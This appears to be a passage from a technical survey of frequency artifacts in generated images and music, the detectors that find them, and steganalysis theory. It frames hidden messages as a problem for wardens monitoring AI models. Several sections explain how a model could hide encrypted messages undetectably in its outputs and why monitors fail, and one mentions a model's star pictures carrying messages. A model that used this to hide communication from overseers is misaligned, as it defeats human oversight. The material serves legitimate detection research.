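Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, describe spectral peaks that typically have periods of 4, 8 or 16 pixels, and show them in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3. To test whether detectors rely on the peaks, they erased the frequencies at and around the peak locations in 1,000 uncompressed images from each of eight generators. They compared the five neural detectors that had worked well enough before the erasure. Erasing the peaks with a period of 8 pixels cut one detector's detection rate by 45% on average and another's by 11%, and barely affected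 the other three.

They also built a detector that only measures the peaks. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms, the version for a period of 8 caught every image from Midjourney and Leonardo AI but only 30% of those from Starry AI. Erasing the peaks cut its detection rate by 83% on average. The peaks are therefore real and sometimes enough to detect a generated image, but a positive result from a neural detector is not evidence that an image has them.

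An inpainting experiment suggests that some neural detectors rely heavily on changes outside the generated content. Inpainting replaces part of a photograph with generated content, such as a new object. A diffusion model usually passes the whole photograph through its autoencoder, which slightly changes even the parts that the user wanted to keep. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) restored the original pixels outside the edited region. The generated content remained, but the accuracy of one frequency-based detector fell from 94.2% to 55.4%, and the accuracy of two commercial services fell from over 90% to about 55%. Their benchmark has 30,000 matched sets of images, but they tested each commercial service on only 1,000 images.

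For the frequency-based detector, they also varied the generated content and the background separately:

| Image | Generated content | Background passed through the autoencoder | Flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | no | no | 1% |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder | no | yes | 91% |
| Inpainted image with the real object put back | no | yes | 88% |
| Ordinary inpainted image | yes | yes | 89% |
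| Inpainted image with the original background put back | yes | no | 11% |

The autoencoder accounts for nearly all of the detector's success. The second row matters most in a search for hidden information. The detector flags real photographs that have only passed through an autoencoder nine times out of ten, although they contain no message and nothing that a model invented. The flag correctly indicates processing but would be misleading as evidence that the scene is fake.

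Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, report a trace that doesn't depend on zero insertion in the last step. In real images the radially averaged power keeps falling up to the highest frequency. In generated ones it falls and then turns up again at the very end. They measure the upturn as

Δ = log₁₀ S(1) − min log₁₀ S(ρ)

where ρ is the frequency on a scale from 0 to 1, S is the power, and the minimum is over the last part of the spectrum. If the power at the end is twice the minimum, Δ is about 0.3. They found the upturn in GANs, diffusion models, generators that build an image piece by piece, and photographs passed through autoencoders.

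They attribute the upturn to the activation function, a simple curve that a network applies to each number between one filter and the next. A filter can only strengthen or weaken existing waves, but an activation function creates new ones. If it squared its input, for instance, cos θ would become ½ + ½ cos 2θ, which contains a wave at twice the frequency. Over many layers, this pushes energy towards the highest frequencies. The upturn almost disappeared when they replaced the activation functions in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder with ones that leave their input unchanged, and in a separate test it was much weaker with random weights. Their proof covers a simplified network without upsampling, so it explains how the upturn can arise but not how much each part of a real generator contributes.

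A detector that uses only an image's frequency spectrum is useful but far from perfect on a mixed set of generators. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection*, trained one on 16,000 real images and 16,000 from Midjourney v6, DALL·E 3 and three versions of Stable Diffusion. Their best version had an accuracy of 85.5% and an AUC of 0.93. Its other scores imply that it caught 82% of the generated images and flagged about 11% of the real ones. If one image in five were generated, only about 65% of the flagged images would be generated ones. The generators date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones may leave different traces.

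### Compression and other processing

Images on the web have usually been compressed, resized or both, which can destroy the trace. When Zhang and colleagues compressed the generated images as JPEGs, the accuracy of their detector trained on horse images fell from 92.9% to 48.1%. Retraining it on compressed images restored accuracy to 89.3%, but because they compressed only the generated images, the detector may partly have learned to recognise compression. Frank and colleagues avoided this problem by altering a random half of all images, both real and generated. Their network scored 71.9% when some test images were JPEGs and 49.0% when some had added noise. Training on similarly altered images raised these scores to 94.8% and 89.6%.

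JPEG compression can also leave a similar trace. It works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and leaves a pattern with that period. Upsampling can produce the same period, so a real photograph can have peaks in the same places as a generated image. Mandelli and colleagues therefore tested only uncompressed images, and expected that simple JPEG compression would make their peak detector give wrong results. Resizing and rotating an image can leave patterns too, because both calculate new pixels from old ones.

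Some detectors are less affected by these changes. After JPEG compression at quality 80, and after blurring, the two commercial services that Nebioglu and colleagues tested still had accuracies of at least 69% and 88%, far above their results on images with restored backgrounds. Li and colleagues consider spectra so fragile that they use them only to train their detector, which then classifies images from their pixels.

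Detectors do poorly on unfamiliar images partly because they learn details specific to the images they train on. In *Frequency Bias Matters*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared ProGAN faces with versions they had compressed, added noise to, or altered to fool detectors. Each treatment produced a different kind of abnormal spectrum. Detectors trained on untreated ProGAN faces did poorly on the treated ones and on StyleGAN images. Removing the high frequencies before training lowered their accuracy on untreated ProGAN faces but raised it on the other images.

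### Does an abnormal spectrum mean a hidden message?

Upsampling, JPEG compression and resizing can all produce bright peaks in an image's spectrum. Finding such peaks therefore doesn't show that the image carries a hidden message, even if ordinary photographs lack them.

Zhang and colleagues showed that two networks trained for different tasks can leave much the same frequency pattern if they share a design. They built a network with the same kind of generator as CycleGAN and trained it only to reproduce real photographs. Then they trained a detector on the spectra of real horse photographs and their reproductions. This detector had an average accuracy of 94.0% on CycleGAN images, although it had not been trained on any. Results varied greatly with the training pictures, and a detector trained on apples averaged only 57.9%.

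A peak is evidence of a hidden message only if it is more likely with a message than without one. Suppose a generator leaves a certain peak in 99% of its pictures, whether or not they contain a message. An investigator who knows that this generator made a picture can't use the peak to tell whether the picture contains a message.

If the investigator doesn't know where the picture came from, the peak may be weak, indirect evidence of a hidden message. Suppose 1 in 1,000 generated pictures and 1 in 10,000 photographs carry a message. Learning that a picture is generated makes a message more likely, but the probability is still only 1 in 1,000. That probability is the same for every picture from the generator, so the peak can't help pick out the ones that carry a message.

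A trace carries a message only if it varies with the message. Information theory expresses this as the mutual information between the message M and the trace T, measured in bits:

I(M; T) = Σ p(m, t) · log₂ [ p(m, t) / (p(m) · p(t)) ]

Here p(m, t) is the probability that the message is m and the trace is t, and the sum runs over all combinations. If the trace is the same whatever the message, p(m, t) equals p(m) · p(t), every logarithm is zero, and the trace carries no information about the message. If a sender instead uses a ripple of 0.05 for "no" and 0.10 for "yes", and both answers are equally likely, two combinations occur, each with probability 0.5. Each contributes 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5, for a total of one bit.

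Variation in a pattern does not prove that information is hidden, because ordinary artifacts vary too. The filter ripple described at the start of this section is proportional to the brightness of the area, so it is twice as strong in a sky of brightness 200 as in a wall of brightness 100, but a viewer can already see that difference in brightness. To show that something is hidden, the investigator has to keep the visible picture the same, change the suspected secret, and check whether the pattern changes. Because generators use random numbers, the pattern also has to change more than it does between repeated runs with the same secret.

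An investigator can also miss a message by measuring only the strength of each wave in the pattern, as most of the detectors above do. For example, the ripples 1, 0.9, 1, 0.9 and 0.9, 1, 0.9, 1, each repeated to fill eight pixels, both have a mean term of 7.6 and a peak with a strength of 0.4. Only the sign of the peak differs. A sender could use the first ripple for "yes" and the second for "no", and these detectors would give the same result for both. An ordinary-looking spectrum therefore doesn't rule out a message.

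A sender can use a generator's frequency artifacts to send a message without modifying them. With access to two generators, the sender might use one for "yes" and the other for "no", and a receiver with a detector like the one Frank and colleagues built could read the answer. Each picture would look like any other from its generator, so an investigator could only discover that the choice of generator carried a message by comparing several pictures with what the sender might have wanted to say.

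Frank and colleagues found a grid of peaks in the average spectrum of 10,000 StyleGAN faces. Such a grid in a portrait's spectrum is therefore good evidence that StyleGAN or something similar made the portrait, but it is not evidence that the portrait encodes a message, such as a meeting place. The portrait might still encode one, because an average could conceal small differences between portraits. To support that suspicion, an investigator would need portraits made for different meeting places, and would have to show that the peaks, or some other feature, differ with the place.

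A CycleGAN map may contain both an artifact and a message. The standard CycleGAN generator uses transposed convolution, which can leave a ripple in every map. The hidden copy of the photograph is also mostly in the high frequencies, so the spectrum of a single map can't separate the two. The tree experiment by Chu and colleagues separated them by subtracting one map from another, which cancels any pattern that both maps share. The remaining difference depended on the photograph, so it meets the condition for a message.

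A faint watermark that a company adds identically to every picture its model makes identifies only the model, but one that encodes the customer's account number varies between customers and carries a payload. An investigator could check for an account-specific watermark by requesting the same picture from two accounts, ideally with the same random numbers, and comparing the results. A difference that recurs with each account would show that the picture reveals who requested it, but not that it also contains a message from the model.

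## Comparing an output with a model of ordinary outputs

An investigator who can't request a second version of a picture can still compare it with a reference distribution. In statistical steganalysis, the investigator chooses a property, measures its distribution in ordinary outputs, and flags outputs whose values don't fit.

### Pairs of grey levels

The oldest tests look for a message in the last binary digit of each pixel, called the least significant bit (LSB). Overwriting this bit can turn a brightness of 20 into 21 or 21 into 20, but never 21 into 22. Grey levels therefore change only within fixed pairs, such as 0 and 1 or 2 and 3.

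Suppose 600 pixels in a photograph have the value 20 and 400 have the value 21. If the sender overwrites the last digit of every pixel with random bits, about 500 pixels end up at each value. For shorter messages, Pak (2013), in *Steganography and steganalysis*, gives the expected counts. If a share q of the pixels carries a bit of payload, about half of those pixels change, so

expected pixels at 20 = (1 − q/2) · 600 + (q/2) · 400

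With q = 0.1, this is 570 + 20 = 590, which leaves 410 pixels at 21.

Westfeld and Pfitzmann (2000), in *Attacks on Steganographic Systems*, based a chi-square test on this levelling of the pairs. In one convenient form, the test computes (a − b)²/(a + b) for each pair with the counts a and b, then adds up the results for the whole image:

| Pixels carrying payload | Value 20 | Value 21 | (a − b)²/(a + b) |
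|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 40 |
| 10% | 590 | 410 | 32.4 |
| All | about 500 | about 500 | about 1 |

When the sender has used every pixel, chance adds an average of about 1 per pair to the total, so a total close to the number of pairs is suspicious and a much larger one is normal. Embedding leaves a + b unchanged, so the tester can calculate the even split from the suspect image and doesn't need the original. The test's reference distribution is based only on the observation that pairs in ordinary photographs are usually uneven.

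The chi-square distribution turns the total into the probability that an image with a full-length message would look at least this uneven. Pak's lecture treats this as the probability that the image contains such a message, but calculating that also requires knowing how common messages are.

The 10% row shows the test's main weakness, which is that many photographs without a message could also have 590 pixels at one value and 410 at the next. If the sender fills the image from the top, the tester can avoid this problem by testing only the top tenth, where every pixel carries a bit. But *Reliable Detection of LSB Steganography in Color and Grayscale Images* (Fridrich, Goljan and Du, 2001) points out that the test detects randomly scattered messages only when they have nearly as many bits as the image has pixels. Westfeld's *Detecting Low Embedding Rates* later refined the test to detect messages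 of about 0.2 bits per pixel in colour images.

A sender who knows about the test can also try to preserve the counts. *Exploiting Preserved Statistics for Steganalysis*, by Böhme and Westfeld, examines a method that does this by skipping certain groups of pixels. The skipping disturbs another statistic, which Böhme and Westfeld used to detect the message. Their test detected this method more reliably than the chi-square test detects the same message hidden by plain overwriting.

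### RS analysis

The chi-square test ignores where the pixels are. Fridrich and colleagues developed a more sensitive test, RS analysis, that compares neighbouring pixels. It divides the image into small groups and measures the roughness of each group by adding up the differences between neighbours. Then it changes some of the pixels by one level and measures again. A group is "regular" (R) if it became rougher and "singular" (S) if it became smoother.

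The test uses two kinds of change. One swaps values within the pairs that LSB embedding uses, such as 20 and 21. The other swaps values within pairs shifted by one level, such as 19 and 20 or 21 and 22. The two sets of pairs should not differ systematically in an ordinary photograph, so both changes should produce about the same numbers of regular and singular groups. Fridrich and colleagues found that this holds very accurately for digital camera images and well for most scans.

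LSB embedding breaks the symmetry because it uses only one set of pairs. Take a perfectly flat patch where every pixel is 20, and consider groups of three pixels of which the test changes the middle one. The ordinary swap turns 20, 20, 20 into 20, 21, 20, and the shifted swap turns it into 20, 19, 20. Both make the group rougher. After embedding, some groups are 20, 21, 20. The ordinary swap now makes such a group smoother (20, 20, 20), but the shifted swap makes it even rougher (20, 22, 20). Counting all the possible groups gives these shares:

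| Pixels carrying payload | Ordinary swap: regular | Ordinary swap: singular | Shifted swap: regular | Shifted swap: singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 86% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| All | 25% | 25% | 100% | 0% |

The remaining groups are as rough as before. Real patches are less tidy, but the gap between the two kinds of swap appears in the same way. It is already clear at 10%, where the chi-square test has little evidence to use, because the swap comparison uses a second measurement of the same image as its reference.

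The gap grows with the length of the message, so the test can also estimate that length. The program flips the last digit of every pixel, repeats the measurements, and extrapolates from the two sets of results to the point where the gap would vanish. In one colour photograph, a short message had flipped 2.44% of the last digits in the red channel, and the estimate was 2.41%. The test was less accurate on a small scanned photograph with no hidden message, where it estimated that 2.5% of the digits had been flipped.

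Across 331 greyscale images with no message, the estimated message length had a standard deviation of 0.5% of the number of pixels. Fridrich and colleagues put the limit of detection at about 0.005 bits per pixel, which is about 164 bytes in an image of 512 by 512 pixels. This limit is one standard deviation, so if the errors follow a bell curve around zero, about 16% of images with no message would have estimates above it. To keep false positives to one in 1,000, a tester would have to ignore estimates below about 1.5%.

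### Rich models and neural detectors

Both tests rely on the closed pairs, and a sender can avoid those by adding or subtracting 1 at random instead of overwriting a digit, since 21 can then become either 20 or 22. A sender can also choose better places to hide. Vlasov (2019), in *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, describes adaptive methods, which assign a cost c to every possible change. The cost is low in a busy street and high in a clear sky. In the version she used, the probability of making a change is

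π = 1/(e^(λc) + 1)

where the sender chooses λ so that the whole message just fits. If λ is 1, a place with a cost of 1 changes 27% of the time and can carry up to 0.84 bits. A place with a cost of 5 changes 0.7% of the time and carries up to 0.06 bits.

Steganalysts responded by measuring thousands of statistics at once. A rich model starts from residuals, the differences between each pixel and a prediction from its neighbours. The simplest prediction is that a pixel equals the one to its left. In the row 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, the residuals are 1, 1, 1, 1. Raising the middle pixel by one level changes them to 1, 2, 0, 1, which is a less common pattern in a smooth area. If the program limits residuals to the five values from −2 to 2, four neighbouring residuals can form 5⁴ = 625 patterns. The program counts how often each pattern occurs, then repeats the count with other prediction rules.

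Almost none of these counts is very informative alone. A classifier learns how to weight them from pairs of images, each with a cover and a version of it that carries a message. According to Vlasov, a leading set of measurements for JPEG images in 2008 had 274 numbers, while the rich model she used had 22,510.

Neural detectors learn what to measure as well as how to weight it. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, compared a rich model with three neural networks on ALASKA II, a collection of 75,000 photographs. The sender used an adaptive method called HILL and spread a payload over a group of images. Dworetzky and Fridrich looked for the largest payload at which the warden's false positive rate and miss rate still averaged 20%. When the sender placed the payload using the same detector as the warden, the sender could hide about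 three times as much with the rich model as with SRNet, one of the neural networks.

This is a clear advantage for neural detectors, but an average error of 20% is far too high for finding rare messages. The experiment also favored the warden, who had training images from the same source and knew the hiding method, the payload's size and how the sender spread it.

### Cover-source mismatch

A detector learns its reference distribution from training images, so it can make errors when the suspect image comes from a different source. These errors are called cover-source mismatch. *Leveraging Data Geometry to Mitigate CSM in Steganalysis* (2023) attributes the differences between sources to the sensor, the camera settings, the subject, later processing and compression.

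As an invented example, suppose a detector measures the variance of brightness in flat areas of a picture. The variance is 1.0 for the camera in the training set, and a message that changes half of the pixels by one level, up or down at random, adds 0.5. A threshold of 1.25 separates pictures with and without messages well in laboratory tests on this camera, but those tests don't reveal how the detector fails on other devices. A second camera has a noisier sensor, with a variance of 1.6, so the detector flags all its pictures, even those without a message. A phone smooths its pictures to a variance of 0.6, and the same message raises this only to 1.1, so the detector misses every message.

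Real detectors use far more measurements than this, but those measurements are also sensitive to processing because they must pick up changes of only one level. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) adds that a similar mismatch occurs when the sender uses a different hiding method or payload size from those in the training set. A detector may therefore fail on a hiding method its developers didn't anticipate, even if it has an accurate model of ordinary images.

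*Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* (2019) describes three remedies from earlier work. The first is to train one detector on a mixture of sources. The other two are to train a separate detector for each source and use the closest match, either for the whole set of suspect images or for each image. Training on a mixture makes a detector more robust, but no single threshold would work for all three cameras in the invented example. Choosing the closest source works only if the collection includes a similar one. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis* suggests that the ultimate solution may be to detect the mismatch and withhold the verdict. That seems right where a false accusation would do serious harm, though a sender could then avoid a verdict by using an unusual source.

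Mismatch is in one way easier to avoid for a warden who monitors an AI model, because the operator of an image generator can produce as many reference pictures as needed with the same version, prompt and settings. A warden who examines photographs from a stranger's camera can't take more with that camera. A new version of the generator or a different decoder would require a new reference set, much as a new camera would.

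This works if the suspect is a user who alters the pictures afterwards. If the model itself may be hiding messages, its outputs are not a safe reference, because some of them may already contain messages. Anwar and colleagues describe this circularity for the written reasoning of language models, where a tester would have to know which samples are free of hidden content before defining normal reasoning. Using another model's outputs as the reference is also risky, since ordinary reasoning differs considerably between models and training methods. The same problem affects text detectors that learn from samples of ordinary writing.

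### Cachin's bound

Even a perfect reference has limits. In 1998, the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed measuring a hiding method's security by the KL divergence between ordinary outputs and outputs with a message:

D = Σ P(x) · log₂ [ P(x)/Q(x) ]

P(x) is the probability of the output x among ordinary outputs, and Q(x) is its probability among outputs with a message. With a base-2 logarithm, D is in bits. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

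A test reduces each output to "flag" or "no flag". Let α be the false positive rate and β the share of messages that the test misses. An ordinary output then gets a flag with probability α, and one with a message gets a flag with probability 1 − β. Processing data can't increase the KL divergence, so the divergence between these two sets of verdicts is at most D:

(1 − α) · log₂ [ (1 − α)/β ] + α · log₂ [ α/(1 − β) ] ≤ D

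If the test never raises a false alarm, α is 0 and the inequality shrinks to log₂(1/β) ≤ D, or

β ≥ 2^(−D)

For independent outputs, the divergences add up. One hundred outputs at 0.01 bits each have a total divergence of 1 bit, so a test with no false alarms misses at least half of the senders, even if it examines all 100 outputs together. Allowing a 1% false alarm rate lowers that minimum only to about 47%. With 1,000 such outputs, the total is 10 bits, and a test with no false alarms misses at least 1 in 1,024 senders.

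As a numerical example using the pair of grey levels, suppose the warden knows that exactly 60% of the pair's pixels should be at grey level 20 and that the pixels are independent.

| Pixels carrying payload | Share at 20 | D per pixel | D for 1,000 pixels | Minimum missed with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 0.0003 bits | 0.3 bits | 81% |
| All | 50% | 0.029 bits | 29 bits | 1 in 550 million |

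The weakness of the chi-square test at 10% is therefore only partly due to the test itself. Any test that uses only the values of these 1,000 pixels and raises no false alarms will miss at least about four messages out of five. RS analysis succeeds because it also uses the relations between neighbouring pixels, which add to D.

Cachin's bound is a minimum, and an actual test may miss far more hidden messages. It is also hard to apply to photographs because nobody knows P. Ker (2010) complains in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* that statistical models of real covers are very inaccurate. A sender who calculates a tiny D from a crude model may be overlooking a relation between pixels that a detector can use.

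### The square-root law

In the table, using ten times as many pixels for payload made D about a hundred times as large. For small payloads, D per pixel grows with the square of the share of pixels used. With a payload of m bits, one to a pixel, in n pixels, that share is m/n, so

total D ≈ n · c · (m/n)² = c · m²/n

where c depends on the cover and the hiding method and is about 0.03 in the example. To keep the total constant, the sender must keep m²/n constant, which means that m can grow only with √n. This is the square-root law. Ker puts it as the amount of securely hidden information being "asymptotically proportional to the square root" of the space available.

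If the sender keeps the total at 0.1 bits, a test with no false alarms misses at least 93% of messages. Under that limit, 1,000 pixels have room for about 58 bits, or 5.8% of the pixels. A million pixels have room for about 1,820 bits, which is about 32 times as many but only 0.18% of the pixels.

Counting pixels gives the same result. The payload moves about m/10 pixels from 20 to 21, which is about 6 pixels in the small image and 182 in the large one. The natural variation in the count grows with √n, from about 15 pixels to about 490. In both images, the effect of the message is a little over a third of the natural variation. If the sender used 5.8% of the pixels in the large image, the effect would be about 5,800 pixels and easy to detect.

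A warden who has an accurate reference and pools a model's outputs over a long period will therefore eventually catch a sender who hides the same number of bits in every output. To avoid detection, the sender has to hide less and less in each new output.

Ker's simplest proof assumes that the pixels are independent and that the payload alters each one independently with the same probability. It also requires altered pixels to have a different distribution from unaltered ones, since otherwise there would be nothing to detect. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extends the proof to covers in which each element depends on the one before it, but still assumes that the changes are independent. The length of the secret key that determines where the payload goes must also grow at least in proportion to the payload, because a short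 key allows only a few arrangements and leaves a pattern that a warden can look for.

Several results depart from the basic law:

- *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that about √n changes can hide about √n · log n bits. The extra factor is plausible because the position of a change can carry information too: one change among 1,024 pixels can indicate any of 1,024 messages, which is 10 bits.
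- *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) points out that the safe payload grows in proportion to n under other models of steganography, and attributes the difference to disagreement about which hiding methods are realistic.
- *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) warns that the law can't be applied directly to real images, because a uniform image is much less secure than a textured one of the same size.

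Vlasov tested the law on two sets of nearly 10,000 photographs each, with an adaptive hiding method and the large JPEG rich model. She found that the law still appeared to hold, and that √n · log n might describe the capacity more precisely.

Dworetzky and Fridrich found that when the sender and the warden had the same detector, the safe payload for a group of images grew roughly with the number of images to the power of 0.8 to 0.85, not the 0.5 of the square-root law. Going from 16 images to 4,096 would multiply the payload by 16 under the square-root law, but by about 84 with an exponent of 0.8. They attribute the faster growth to images that hardly affect the detector's score however much the sender hides in them. A sender with a copy of the detector can find those images and fill them first.

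This advantage shrank when the warden used a different detector. When the sender relied on the rich model and the warden used SRNet, the exponent fell to 0.5, or to 0.4 with a greedier way of distributing the payload. In the paper's theoretical model, the warden's detector only has to be different from the sender's, not better, which is a good reason for a warden not to publish which detector it uses.

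### Perfect and computational security

The square-root law applies to imperfect methods, which change the distribution of outputs. A method is perfectly secure if it leaves the distribution unchanged, so that D is 0. By the inequality, β must then equal 1 − α, so a test flags outputs with hidden messages exactly as often as innocent ones. More outputs don't help the warden, and the sender can hide the same amount in each one indefinitely.

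Suppose a language model gives "blue" a probability of 1/2 for the next word, and "grey" and "clear" 1/4 each. A program normally uses random numbers to pick the word. To hide a message, the sender uses the bits of the encrypted payload instead, and writes "blue" if the next bit is 0, "grey" if the next two bits are 10, and "clear" if they are 11. Encrypted bits look random, so each word still appears with its usual probability. A receiver with the same model and prompt can convert the words back into bits and decrypt them.

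Real probabilities are rarely such convenient fractions, so simple codes distort them. Yan and colleagues list four methods, published between 2023 and 2026, that leave the model's distribution unchanged at every step.

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) introduced a definition of security against a warden with limited computing power. The warden's advantage is the difference between the probability that it reports a message when there is one and the probability that it reports a message when there is none. A method is secure if this advantage is negligible for every warden whose computing time stays within reasonable bounds. The paper proved that such methods exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

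Their construction requires only the ability to draw samples of the cover, not knowledge of its probabilities. To send one bit, the sender draws an ordinary message, such as an email, and uses a secret key to compute a 0 or a 1 from it. If the result matches the bit, the sender sends the email. Otherwise, the sender draws a second email and sends it whatever its computed value. A warden without the key can't distinguish the computed values from random bits, so to the warden the selection favours no particular email. The email sent gives the wrong bit at most about three times in eight, and an error-correcting code corrects these errors.

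### Can a message escape every test of the output?

These results support an argument that some hidden messages are undetectable from the outputs alone:

1. A test of the outputs uses nothing else, so how often it raises a flag depends only on their distribution.
2. The sender can produce outputs with exactly the distribution that the warden considers ordinary.
3. The payload, once encrypted with a key that the warden lacks, looks like random bits.
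4. The sender can use these bits in place of random numbers without changing the probability of any output.
5. Outputs with and without a message therefore have the same distribution, and every test flags both equally often.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. With ordinary encryption, it holds for every test that a warden could feasibly run. For it to hold against a warden with unlimited computing power, the key would have to be random and as long as the payload.

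The assumption that the cover distribution is known is doubtful for photographs. Filler and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone will construct a perfectly secure method for complex covers such as digital media, because neither side knows the source perfectly. The assumption is much more plausible for text from a language model, because the model computes the probabilities itself. Hopper and colleagues warn that their proofs assume a perfect sampler, which can make independent draws and be rewound to an earlier point. They doubt that a person could act as such a sampler, but a program that runs a language model can.

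The sender's output must match what the warden expects. If the sender passes off a model's text as a person's own writing, the text must resemble human writing, and imitating the model perfectly doesn't help. Where only people should be writing, signs of machine authorship may be enough to prompt an investigation.

A sender doesn't always need to know the full distribution. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives perfectly secure methods for sources with finite memory, in which each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones. But it also shows that a sender must make some assumptions about the source.

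The methods that Yan and colleagues list replace the program that picks words from the model's probabilities, so they suit a person who runs a model on their own computer. A model that hid a message without outside help would normally not control that program, so it would have to alter the probabilities instead. The text might still look ordinary, but a warden who recorded the probabilities could notice that the model gave some words unusually high ones.

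Without a shared key, a warden who knows the method can extract the message just as the receiver does. The star pictures made by Claude Fable 5.1 had this weakness, and another company's model could often read them. Encryption also prevents a subtler mistake that Pak describes. If the payload is always an unencrypted "yes" or "no", the sender's program keeps producing the same two pictures, and the repetition exposes the sender even though each picture looks natural.

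A sender and receiver don't always have to agree on a secret beforehand. In *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks*, Backes and Cachin develop a theory of steganography with public keys, where the receiver publishes one key for senders to use and keeps another private. For two copies of an AI model, it is an open question where a private key would come from, since their shared weights aren't secret from a warden who also has them.

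Computers round numbers, so the match between the distributions is never quite exact. Suppose a word has a probability of 1/3 and the sender's program can only represent multiples of 1/256. The closest multiple is 85/256, or about 0.332. Each such word adds about 0.0000055 bits to D, so D reaches 1 bit after about 180,000 of them. With multiples of 1/65,536, it takes about 12 billion. Rounding therefore gives a warden very little evidence unless the program is carelessly written.

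Inexact computation is more of a problem for the receiver. Yan and colleagues describe two ways it can garble the payload. The receiver's computer may calculate slightly different probabilities from the sender's, or it may divide the text into tokens differently, such as by reading "any" and "one" as the single token "anyone". Some remedies for the second problem change the distribution, so they are not perfectly secure. One method in their survey, SyncPool, guarantees that the receiver's tokens match and leaves the distribution unchanged, but it needs more computation than the fastest alternatives.

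Even if a sender matches the distribution of ordinary text perfectly, a warden who also sees what the receiver does next can still detect the hidden message, because the message is useful only if somebody acts on it. Anwar and colleagues propose a test that measures how much an output helps different readers with a task, so it needs no reference distribution.

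## Audio: generator traces and hidden messages in sound

The frequency tests for images can be applied to sound almost unchanged. A file with a sampling rate of 48 kHz stores 48,000 values a second and can represent frequencies up to half that rate, 24 kHz. Many music generators first produce a short sequence of tokens. The decoder of a neural codec, a network that compresses and rebuilds sound, then turns the tokens into a waveform. Like an image generator, the decoder has to upsample, which leaves peaks in the spectrum.

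### Peaks set by the architecture

In *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues worked out where these peaks should appear. As in images, a transposed convolution copies the spectrum of its input. The copies include the strong component at zero frequency, so a peak appears at every multiple of the input's sampling rate. The next layer copies those peaks along with the rest of the spectrum.

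The decoder of EnCodec, a widely used neural codec, lengthens its input by factors of 8, 5, 4 and 2, or 320 times in total. To produce 48,000 values a second it must start from 150, so peaks can appear at

0, 150, 300, 450, … 24,000 Hz

This gives 161 positions. The calculation uses only the network's design, not its training music or learned weights. The filters could in principle cancel the peaks, but each filter has only a few weights, so it is unlikely to remove every peak.

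To check this, Afchar and colleagues trained another codec, DAC, four times. Two runs used the same music with different random seeds, and the other two used different music collections. The peaks appeared at the same frequencies in all four versions, though their heights differed slightly.

The mathematical argument in the paper by Afchar and colleagues covers only simple chains of layers. A conference reviewer asked whether it also applies to generators that produce a spectrogram (a picture of the frequencies over time) and convert it to sound in a separate step. The reviewers noted that researchers already knew about upsampling artifacts, and saw the novelty in using them to detect generated music.

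### From a song to a verdict

The detector that Afchar and colleagues built has four steps, the first of which is to average the spectra of many short stretches of the song. Notes and chords change over the song and blur together in the average, while the decoder's peaks stay at the same frequencies.

The second step subtracts a baseline that follows the low points of the averaged spectrum. Suppose seven neighbouring frequencies have these strengths in decibels:

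40, 39, 45, 37, 36, 42, 34

The baseline through the low points is 40, 39, 38, 37, 36, 35, 34, and subtracting it leaves

0, 0, 7, 0, 0, 7, 0

The third step keeps only the band from 5 to 16 kHz. Melodies are strongest below this band, and MP3 compression often removes frequencies above it. For EnCodec, 73 of the 161 possible peaks fall inside the band.

Finally, a logistic regression turns the remaining values a₁, a₂, … into a probability that the song is synthetic:

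p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + Σ wᵢaᵢ)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Frequencies where the decoder leaves peaks tend to get positive weights, so anyone can see from the weights which peaks led to a result.

In the first test, the researchers made synthetic tracks by passing human songs through three neural decoders. The detector correctly classified 99.87% of human tracks and at least 99.68% of the synthetic tracks from each decoder. As with photographs passed through an autoencoder, a positive result shows that a certain kind of network produced the waveform, not that a machine composed the music.

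The second test used songs from two commercial services, Suno and Udio. The detector caught every song from the two versions in its training set, and at least 99.9% from two older versions of Suno that were not in the set. It caught only 39.8% from a version of Udio that was also not in the set, perhaps because the company had changed the architecture. In an earlier study, a much larger neural network caught 96% of songs from that version, so they must contain other traces. The human songs in this test came from a different collection than the one in the original benchmark, which may have made it easier to tell human and generated songs apart.

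### Unfamiliar generators and unfamiliar music

Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *MUSEBENCH*, tested the same method on ten-second clips from ten generators. When all ten were in the training set, it missed 2.8% of generated clips and flagged 2.0% of human ones. With 30-second clips, which give the average more time to blur the music, these rates fell to 1.2% and 0.7%. The researchers then left out one generator at a time:

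| Generator | Clips missed when it was in the training set | Clips missed when it was left out |
|---|---|---|
| MAGNeT | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| MusicGen | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Suno | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Udio | 3.6% | 61.3% |
| Stable Audio Open | 1.8% | 92.7% |
| Riffusion | 3.6% | 96.6% |
| Lyria RealTime | 15.6% | 97.3% |

MAGNeT and MusicGen both use EnCodec, so a detector that has learned the peaks from one should recognise the other. Liu and colleagues suggest that shared training music may also help detectors in general transfer between the two generators. For this detector, the shared decoder seems the better explanation, because changing the training music did not move DAC's peaks. Riffusion works on spectrograms, the case the reviewer had asked about. It leaves a trace that the detector can learn, but the trace apparently doesn't resemble those of the other generators.

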